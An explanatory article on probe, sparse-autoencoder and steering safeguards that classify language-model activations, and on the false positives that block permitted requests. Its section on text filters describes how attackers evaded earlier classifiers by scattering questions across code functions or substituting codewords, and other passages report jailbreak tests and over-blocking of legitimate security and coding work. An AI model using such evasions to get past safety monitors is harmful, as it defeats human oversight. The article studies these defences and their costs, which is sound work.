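# False Positives and Accountability When Classifiers on a Model's Internal Features Restrict What It Does

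## Reading and changing a model's internal state

Activation-based safeguards decide whether an AI model may help with a request by examining the numbers the model computes while processing it. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini turn text into long lists of numbers, transform those lists through many layers, and then predict the next piece of text. In 2026 both companies ran small classifiers on the intermediate numbers to catch people seeking help with, for example, cyberattacks. A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, here "restrict" and "let through".

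Classifiers that read a model's internal features sometimes restrict a request that the provider's own rules allow, an error called a false positive. The user then gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. The error is hard to contest because only the provider can inspect the numbers behind the decision.

### Activations and directions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, it then holds one list of numbers for each token. This list is a vector, usually written *h*, and is called the token's activation at that layer. It is the model's internal state at that point. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. A toy model could have just two, such as *h* = (3, 4).

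Concepts tend to correspond roughly to directions rather than to single entries, which seldom have a meaning a person could name. For instance, activations from text about malware lie further along some direction than activations from text about gardening. The dot product measures how far *h* lies along a direction *d* by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the malware direction in the toy model is *d* = (0.6, 0.8), then *d·h* = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, a strong reading. A different token with *h* = (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, no sign of malware.

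### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes

score = σ(*w·h* + *b*)

where *w* is a direction, *b* is a fixed offset, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −4. The activation (3, 4) gives 5 − 4 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The activation (4, −3) gives −4, and σ(−4) is about 0.02. The provider picks a threshold and acts on anything above it. At a threshold of 0.5 the first token triggers the safeguard, and at 0.9 it doesn't. A real request has many tokens, so a working probe also needs a rule for combining their scores, the plainest being an average.

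Developers set *w* and *b* by training the probe on labeled examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They collected prompts labeled as attacks or as harmless, ran them through the model, and saved the activations from a middle layer. They then adjusted the probe, but not the model, until the probe's scores matched the labels as closely as possible. This method adds little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway to answer. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with virtually no extra computation.

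Training a probe finds the direction in the model's internal state that best separates harmful examples from harmless ones. If the harmful examples are full of hacking vocabulary and the harmless ones aren't, a direction for hacking vocabulary will separate them, but a security engineer's ordinary questions will lie along it too. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse as their test case partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. For a general audience, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares what a probe picks up to the model's gut intuitions, which is generous given that a probe may be detecting only vocabulary.

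### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a whole dictionary of directions from unlabeled text. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero:

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑₙ꜀*h* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

Here *W*ₑₙ꜀ is a table of learned weights, and *f* is a rule that keeps a few values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by its own direction and adds the results to approximate the original *h*. Each decoder direction is a feature, and each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature in the activation *h*.

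Suppose the toy dictionary holds three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder scores each by its dot product with *h* = (3, 4). The scores are 3, 4 and 5. If *f* keeps only the largest, *z* = (0, 0, 5). The decoder then computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which recovers the activation exactly from a single active feature. Real dictionaries are far larger and recover activations only approximately.

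Features have no names when training ends. A person, or another language model, reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a short label, such as "malware". The label is a guess at what those passages share. A classifier can then take *z* as its input instead of *h*, in the hope that engineers will find its decisions easier to explain.

### Steering vectors

Everything so far leaves the activation alone. Steering changes it, by adding a chosen direction *v* while the model runs:

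*h′* = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α moves the activation away from the concept. With *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and α = −2.5, the activation (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 2), and the malware reading falls from 5 to 2.5. Engineers can get *v* by subtracting the average activation on ordinary text from the average on text about the concept, or by taking a feature from a sparse autoencoder. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the company had altered it through such a feature.

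Steering in the toy example also has a side effect. If the direction (1, 0) stands for "computer code", steering lowers the reading for code from 3 to 1.5. This unintentionally weakens the model at code, because the two directions overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable when a dictionary has more features than the activation has entries.

### What can follow a detection

Attaching a probe to a model does not by itself change the model's answers. The probe's score affects users only if the provider uses it to trigger an action.

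The strictest consequence is refusal, where the system stops the request or cuts off the response. A milder one is fallback, where the system sends the request to a less capable model. The main example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, flagged requests in its apps go to the most recent Claude Opus model, then Opus 4.8, but those on the Messages API, the interface for developers, are blocked by default. By August, the fallback model was the newer Opus 5.

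Fallback lowers performance, even though the user still gets an answer. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a command-line environment, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, falling back to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of its attempts. The same model without these safeguards scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 on its own scored 82.7%.

A provider can also respond to a detection by altering the model's activations (steering) to make it less useful on the detected subject. The user still gets an answer from the model they asked for.

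The provider can also log the case without restricting the response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that does this, though without a probe. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation. Its output includes the kind of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. A false positive in this system takes up some of a reviewer's time and perhaps reduces the user's privacy, but the user has already received the answer.

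### Text filters and trained refusals

Before providers used probes, they restricted models in other ways that they still use. One is a text filter, a separate classifier (often itself a language model) that receives only the user's prompt, the model's output or both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around an earlier Anthropic system that checked prompts and outputs separately. Some scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, so the output looked harmless without the prompt, which the output filter never received.

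To answer a disguised question, a model has to work out what the disguise stands for, and a probe has access to the internal state in which it has done so. Anthropic argues that internal representations are therefore much harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs. But Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense, and they cite work arguing that this may be impossible. Text filters have also improved. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a classifier that received both sides of the conversation cut serious vulnerabilities from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, although it cost 50% more to run than the filters it replaced. The same researchers found that probes and text classifiers catch partly different things, which is a good reason to combine them, but combining them makes errors harder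 to trace because a block may depend on both scores together.

The other older method is to train the model itself to refuse. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, and the model produces the refusal as ordinary text. There is no separate score, and no threshold that the provider can adjust when too many customers complain. Kramár and colleagues consider current refusal training too easy to break to be sufficient by itself. Restrictions can also be placed outside the weights. Among Anthropic's 2026 releases, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, and differs from it because of additional safeguards.

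### Four outcomes

A request is either permitted or forbidden under the provider's policy, and the system either restricts it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | System restricts it | System lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy forbids the request** | True positive | False negative |
| **Policy allows the request** | False positive | True negative |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the toy request that scored 0.73, and a threshold of 0.9 would not. Flagging it is a false positive if it came from a student with a permitted question, and letting it through is a false negative if it came from a criminal. As long as some permitted requests score higher than some forbidden ones, no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

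"Positive" here means only that the system acted, and "true" means only that the action matched the policy. Anthropic writes in its published account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that it intends to block penetration testing, in which companies pay for authorized break-ins to find their own weaknesses. Blocking a tester who has a signed contract is therefore a true positive, even if the work is legitimate. Blocking an analyst who is going through server logs is a false positive, because Anthropic lists log analysis among the uses it does not mean to restrict. The company also deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it counts the benign ones among them as false positives too.

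The number of false positives also depends on where in the system they are counted. In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. If the first detector flags a harmless request and the second clears it, the user is not affected, so the first can be wrong quite often without anyone outside the company noticing.

Tests made up entirely of forbidden requests can't reveal false positives, because a system that blocked every request would get a perfect score. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Under Anthropic's policy, that makes 407 true positives and three false negatives.

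### What runs on live traffic

Two major providers use probes in production. In its system card, Anthropic describes a probe for cyber misuse on Fable 5 that screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a language-model classifier. The classifier's verdict and the probe's together determine whether the exchange is blocked. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Some classifiers on these products may not be probes. Anthropic calls its biology classifiers "smaller, automated AI systems", which could also describe text filters. Anthropic designed the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as those on Fable 5, but to allow more vulnerability finding.

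There is much less evidence of steering being used to restrict a model. When Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, its system card announced a safeguard against helping to develop rival frontier models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, which said the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". (Prompt modification alters the text that reaches the model, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of extra trained weights.) Users would not have known. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that the reaction was fierce and that Anthropic switched to visible fallback within 48 hours. The revised card mentions only "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic therefore confirmed that it altered the model's behavior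 during use, but the original wording lists steering vectors only as one possible method, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ever applied one to a customer's request. Steering is routine in testing. For example, the system card reports experiments in which Anthropic's researchers steered Mythos 5 against its internal representation of being graded.

No provider appears to have publicly confirmed that it uses sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features to block or weaken requests on a live model. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the nearest documented case, in which Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, runs classifiers on SAE features to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents and remove them before further processing. Goodfire, an interpretability company that built the system with Rakuten, calls it the first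 known enterprise use of SAEs as a guardrail for language models. But the system is meant to protect privacy and doesn't limit what the answering model can do. Its features come from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that runs alongside that model. The published description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards includes a probe and a language-model classifier, but no labeled feature that Anthropic could cite as the reason for a block.

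## How a probe on internal activations blocks a request

Suppose a developer asks Claude or Gemini why a login service keeps crashing and pastes in a server log with dozens of lines about failed passwords. As the model processes the text through its layers (the forward pass), the probe scores each token's activation. A fixed rule combines these scores into one number. If the number is below a threshold, the model answers, and the developer never learns that there was a check. If it's above the threshold, a second classifier that uses more compute usually examines the text before the system blocks anything.

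Failed passwords also appear in the logs of real break-ins, so some of those tokens may well score high. Whether the developer gets an answer depends on how many high-scoring tokens it takes to reach the threshold and how much weight the second classifier's output gets.

The probes in Google's published work score only what the user sends. Anthropic's system keeps scoring while the model writes, so it can block a request in the middle of an answer or late in a long task. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged attempts on ExploitBench after an average of 27 turns. A mistaken block that late can waste a lot of work.

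### From token scores to one score

For each token, a linear probe computes *w·h* + *b*, called the logit, before applying the sigmoid. A positive logit indicates that "harmful" is more likely than "harmless".

Suppose a probe produces one logit per token for two five-token messages. The first message's logits are −2, −2, 6, −2 and −2, with a spike at a single token. The second's are −2, 3, 3, 3 and −2, which are moderately high in the middle. Different rules for combining each message's logits give very different results.

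| Rule | One spike | Sustained run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest mean of three neighboring tokens | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| Highest moving average | 2.25 | 2.5 |

The moving average starts at 0, and after every token it becomes half the new logit plus half the old average. With a threshold of 1.5, the mean flags neither message and the maximum flags both. The mean of three neighboring logits flags only the second. The moving average flags both, because a very high logit still adds a lot to the average after it is halved.

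One alarming word can make the probe's score spike, so blocking only when the score stays high protects people like the developer with the log. But the same rule may miss a short forbidden request buried in a long prompt, because that also causes only a brief spike.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count:

score = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*v·h*ⱼ), where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q·h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q·h*ₖ)

Here *v* is a direction for harmfulness and *q* is a direction for relevance, both learned in training. The weights *a*ⱼ add up to 1, so the result is still an average, but the user's question can count for more than the pages of log around it.

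### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described how Anthropic developed its current design for a system that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation, published in 2025, required about 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The researchers replaced its separate prompt and output filters with an exchange classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 that rates both sides of the conversation together. It rates the prompt first, then rates the exchange so far each time the guarded model writes another batch of tokens.

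In a cascade built to reduce compute, a language model about a third the size of the full classifier screened every exchange and escalated roughly 10% of them to the full classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The screening model accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so it was the obvious part to replace.

A linear probe could do the same screening with very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

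| System | Added computation (first generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list before scoring them. In tests on recorded jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a safeguard), using every layer let the fewest attacks through, about 1.4%. During training, the researchers averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens so that one spurious spike could not flag a whole conversation. In live use, the system instead keeps a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

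Training such a probe is hard because the labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe has to score each token as it arrives. Two conversations might open with the same harmless question about laboratory ventilation, and only one might go on to discuss nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position's error in proportion to exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the averaged logit and τ is an adjustable constant. Positions with low logits get little weight, so there is almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, a high logit gets a large weight and thus a large penalty, which suits a system in which a single alarm cuts off everything after it.

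When the probe's score exceeds the first threshold, a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

Suppose the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2. The final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. If the system blocked everything above 0, it would block this exchange even though the second classifier's score alone favored allowing it. Anthropic's summary for a general audience compares escalation to passing a case to a manager. Here the probe, which corresponds to the junior employee, has slightly more than half the weight, though this is only a rough measure of its influence because the two logits may not be on the same scale.

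The researchers tested the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting December 1, 2025. They used a shadow deployment, a trial that runs a new system on live requests, usually without letting it act on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the first generation. In the paper, however, the figure is a share of all queries, so it includes any harmful queries that were correctly flagged.

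The 87% also depends on which version of the first-generation system is the baseline. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's 0.050% is about a third lower than that, but higher than the 0.036% for the cascade of two text classifiers. These figures come from different periods and partly different models, so small gaps may mean little. The clear gains from adding the probe were less computation and greater resistance to attack. In separate tests, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

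Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness in the system, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, which causes problems for probes. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for detecting cyberattack requests on short prompts, because training on long ones required 22 times the resources. They then tested the probes on long prompts, some harmless and some with an attack inserted among pages of code.

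The linear probe that averaged its logits over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. If 50 tokens of a forbidden request have logits of 6 and the other 99,950 tokens have logits of −2, the mean is −1.996, practically the same as for harmless code.

The researchers' MultiMax probe does the opposite. It has several scoring directions, called heads, and for each head it keeps only the highest-scoring token:

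score = Σ over heads of maxⱼ(*v·y*ⱼ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it. Adding harmless code can't lower a maximum, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* tokens is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and about 59% for 900,000. On long prompts, one MultiMax probe caught every attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

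The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest. Like a simple maximum, the result doesn't depend on prompt length, but it requires more than one suspicious token. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. It found MultiMax-like designs on its own, and the best of them performed about as well as the selected probe.

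To measure false positives, the researchers used harmless prompts of four kinds:

- **Ordinary prompts**: everyday coding requests, with personal information removed.
- **Security prompts**: requests that superficially resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or a request to review code for weaknesses. Cybersecurity experts selected and labeled them.
- **Security conversations**: synthetic exchanges that seem to be building toward an attack and never get there.
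- **Long prompts**: ordinary coding requests padded with whole code repositories, to more than 900,000 tokens on average.

The first four columns of figures below show how often each detector wrongly flagged these prompts. The last column shows how many attacks in long prompts each detector missed.

| Detector | Ordinary | Security prompts | Security conversations | Long | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
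| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

All the published rates for security conversations are multiples of 1/61, so there were apparently only about 61 of them, and differences of a few points between those rates could be chance. The selected probe flagged harmless security prompts almost ten times as often as ordinary ones, and a gap that large is less likely to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the text itself, flagged even more of the harmless security prompts, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

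The gap between the false positive rates on ordinary prompts and harmless security prompts is partly due to how Kramár and colleagues chose to weight errors. They combined their error rates *e* into a single weighted average, Σ*w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ. False positives on ordinary prompts, such as questions about cooking or spreadsheets, had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security prompts, such as questions about defending a network, 2. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts therefore counted 25 times as much as the rate on harmless security prompts. The researchers justify these weights by saying that real attacks are very rare and that flagging an occasional harmless security prompt is acceptable.

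The researchers chose each threshold on a separate validation set that contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks. The probes' training data included harmless security prompts, but the validation set did not, so the researchers did not adjust the thresholds to avoid blocking people who write such prompts.

The Gemini work also includes a cascade, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and immediately flags those that score above the upper one. A language model alone decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost, though the error bars are wide. Compared with Anthropic's design, this cascade has a second model review only the doubtful cases, so it can't correct the probe's most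 confident mistakes.

These findings informed the probes that Google runs in production, but the error rates above come from test sets and not from live traffic.

### What a second stage saves

Imagine a million permitted requests. The probe wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 50,000. If the system blocked on the probe's word alone, 50,000 people would have a complaint. Instead it passes those requests to a second classifier, which wrongly confirms 1% of them. The system blocks 500, or 0.05% of the total:

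P(blocked) = P(probe flags) × P(classifier confirms, given that the probe flagged) = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

These numbers are close to those in the trial of Constitutional Classifiers++, where the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged about 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably real attempts to get forbidden help.

The 1% applies only to requests that the probe has already flagged, and the second classifier's false positive rate on all requests can be different. Suppose the second classifier, working alone on all million requests, would wrongly flag 0.1%, or 1,000. If its errors were independent of the probe's, it would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the 50,000 requests the probe flagged, and the system would wrongly block 50 requests. If the probe had flagged all 1,000 of the second classifier's false positives, the system would wrongly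 block 1,000 requests, as many as the second classifier would block without the probe.

The two stages probably make some of the same mistakes. They are usually trained on the same examples, and in Cunningham and colleagues' experiments the probe was trained on labels from another text classifier. Both stages can wrongly flag a harmless request full of alarming vocabulary. Anthropic's weighting also ties the two decisions together, because the probe's score counts toward the final decision as well as the first.

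Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers catch partly different things. Their evidence comes from jailbreak attempts, where the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This is little evidence about whether the two stages wrongly flag the same harmless requests. Judging by the production figures, many false positives may survive a cascade. The exchange classifier alone refused 0.038% of traffic, and the cascade of two text classifiers refused 0.036%, although the models had changed in between.

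Engineers also have a reason to make the first stage oversensitive. The second classifier never examines what the first one lets through, so the system's recall, the share of forbidden requests it flags, can't exceed the first stage's. If each stage catches 95% of the forbidden requests that reach it, the cascade catches about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold of their text cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

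Lowering the threshold has a drawback. With the same imaginary classifiers, the added requests are less suspicious, so the second classifier confirms a smaller share of them, but the total number it confirms still rises.

| Permitted requests the probe flags | Share of those the classifier confirms | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

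Moving from the first row to the second also quadruples the second classifier's computation, which is nearly all the computation in a cascade that starts with a probe.

### Fable 5's cyber safeguard

Anthropic modeled Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguard on its constitutional classifiers, so here too a probe screens everything and then shares the final decision with a language-model classifier. Anthropic's system card describes the safeguard but does not give the weight of each in that decision.

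The 0.05% figure from Constitutional Classifiers++ shouldn't be applied to this system, because few people ask a chatbot anything that resembles a question about nerve agents, whereas much of Fable 5's work is programming, which overlaps with hacking all the time. Anthropic also built the training data around attacks. It collected exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added more from automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

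10a Labs, one of the outside testers, found that the classifiers reacted not only to risky keywords but also to the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. This makes it harder to get an attack past them by splitting it into pieces. It may also mean that when the safeguard wrongly stops a long debugging session, the block can't be traced to any single message.

Anthropic said at launch that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to release the model sooner and would improve precision later. The first major change was a new classifier, which the company trained after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguard. The new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that it also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

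By September the first stage had apparently become broader. Anthropic writes in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the probe escalates any traffic it flags as "cyber related", whereas the earlier card said "suspicious". OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues, with a fast classifier that only determines whether the topic comes up. A first stage like that can't distinguish an attacker from a defender, so that judgment is left almost entirely to the second stage. Anthropic nevertheless expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though it expected the safeguard to trigger more often than the one on Opus 5, a less capable model. A cascade can escalate more traffic and still block less if its second stage improves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the version released in November still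 has cyber and biology safeguards.

Each new model also needs a new probe, because *w* is a direction in one model's activations. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking a near-copy of the safeguard on Opus 4.8, it could reuse the text classifier but had to train a separate probe on that model. An error rate measured on one model therefore may not hold for the next, even when the training data stay the same.

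That public contest drew about 100,000 attempts by June 5, 2026. None broke the safeguard in general, but two each got the model to complete a single task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had faster success with Fable 5 itself, obtaining answers to individual harmful questions within hours. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it through a long attack. Anthropic treats the classifiers as one layer of protection alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact.

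## Sparse-autoencoder features as detectors, and why activation classifiers misfire

The probes that guard Claude and Gemini work directly on activations. If a provider used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead, and a feature labeled "malware" triggered a block, the label would seem to explain the block.

### Building a detector from features

In the simplest design, an engineer searches the dictionary for a feature with a suitable label, such as "pathogen", and the system blocks any request that activates the feature above a threshold. This requires almost no training data. But policies usually forbid particular kinds of help with a subject, not the subject itself, and an autoencoder trained on unlabeled text may never learn a feature for that distinction.

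The engineer can also ignore the labels and choose features by how well they separate examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this by computing a gap for each feature *i*:

gapᵢ = |mean of *z*ᵢ on positive examples − mean of *z*ᵢ on negative examples|

In a misuse detector, the positive examples are forbidden requests. Suppose a "malware" feature averages 3.0 on forbidden requests and 1.0 on permitted ones, a gap of 2.0. A "computer code" feature averages 2.5 and 2.4, a gap of 0.1. A "question mark" feature averages 0.2 and 1.1, a gap of 0.9, because the writer of the permitted examples happened to phrase them as questions. The method keeps the *k* features with the largest gaps and trains a linear probe on them instead of on the raw activation. With *k* = 2, it would keep "malware" and "question mark". The system would then be more likely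 to block requests phrased as instructions than requests phrased as questions.

A third option is to force the autoencoder to learn the wanted feature. *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) reserves one feature for a concept such as toxicity and penalizes the autoencoder during training when that feature's value disagrees with human or automated labels. A decision tree then needed up to 98% fewer steps to recognize the concept than with an ordinary SAE. But the reserved feature's value is a dot product plus an offset, trained on labeled examples, so the feature is very close to a linear probe.

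### Features compared with dense probes

Researchers call a probe on the raw activation a dense probe because it uses every entry. They usually compare detectors by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so we can't use it to work out how many permitted requests a system would block.

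In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of how well SAE features detect harmful intent. They trained detectors on harmful and harmless prompts to the open model Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks. Some of the harmless ones contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as a count of its words. They then tested the detectors on other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks.

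The dense probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on this unfamiliar data. The best single feature couldn't even separate the training examples. A classifier on about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the researchers trained dense probes on the autoencoder's approximate copy of each activation, the AUC on unfamiliar data fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder was discarding information that the probe needed. After these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

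Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, using 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to news headlines. Classifiers on SAE features beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of the datasets. The researchers had expected features to help when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled, but found no improvement on average in those cases.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, earlier preliminary work at Anthropic by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, found that features had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when the classifier could use every token instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the comparison was too easy. In their version, features that used every token won 19.6% of the time against last-token probes, but only 8.7% once an attention probe was added to the comparison.

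One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, criticized the negative results because the study tested every task at the same layer. The model may represent some concepts with a few clean features only at another layer, and the wrong layer would most hurt a classifier limited to a few features. The objection is fair because the researchers had picked the layer where ordinary probes did best.

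SAE features have also performed better in some comparisons. Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that features outperformed raw activations when little computation was available at run time. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) covers detectors that are trained only on safe prompts and flag whatever looks unusual. Switching to SAE features raised the mean AUC of these detectors from 0.692 to 0.806. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, got opposite results on two models. On Llama 3.1 8B, features had an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for a dense probe, but on Gemma 3 27B, features had the higher accuracy, at 76.2% compared with 68.3%.

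Features also did better in Rakuten's production system. To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained the detectors on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The SAE-based classifier found more of the personal data in real messages than dense or attention probes did. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the data. It also cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting larger models that performed about as well. An F1 score of 96% implies a precision of at least 92%, so at most 8% of what the classifier flagged was not personal data.

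A small text classifier fine-tuned for the task still matched the SAE-based one at finding exact matches and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones, including the large difference between synthetic and real messages, the Japanese text, and an autoencoder with relatively few features for its size. On English-only data, features had no advantage over dense probes. Personal data is also easier to detect than misuse, because identifying a phone number doesn't depend on who sends it, while whether a request for exploit code is permitted can depend on its purpose.

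Features seem most useful when labeled examples are missing or unlike real traffic. Anthropic and Google have large collections of labeled attacks, so switching to features probably wouldn't make their classifiers much more accurate.

### Alarming words in harmless sentences

Both kinds of detector can fire on words associated with harm when no harm is present. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do real damage. Because words like "emergency" might give the label away, they trained a simple word-counting classifier on their roughly 8,000 synthetic examples and deleted the ones it classified most easily. The finished probe still rated the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught about 43% of the high-stakes cases.

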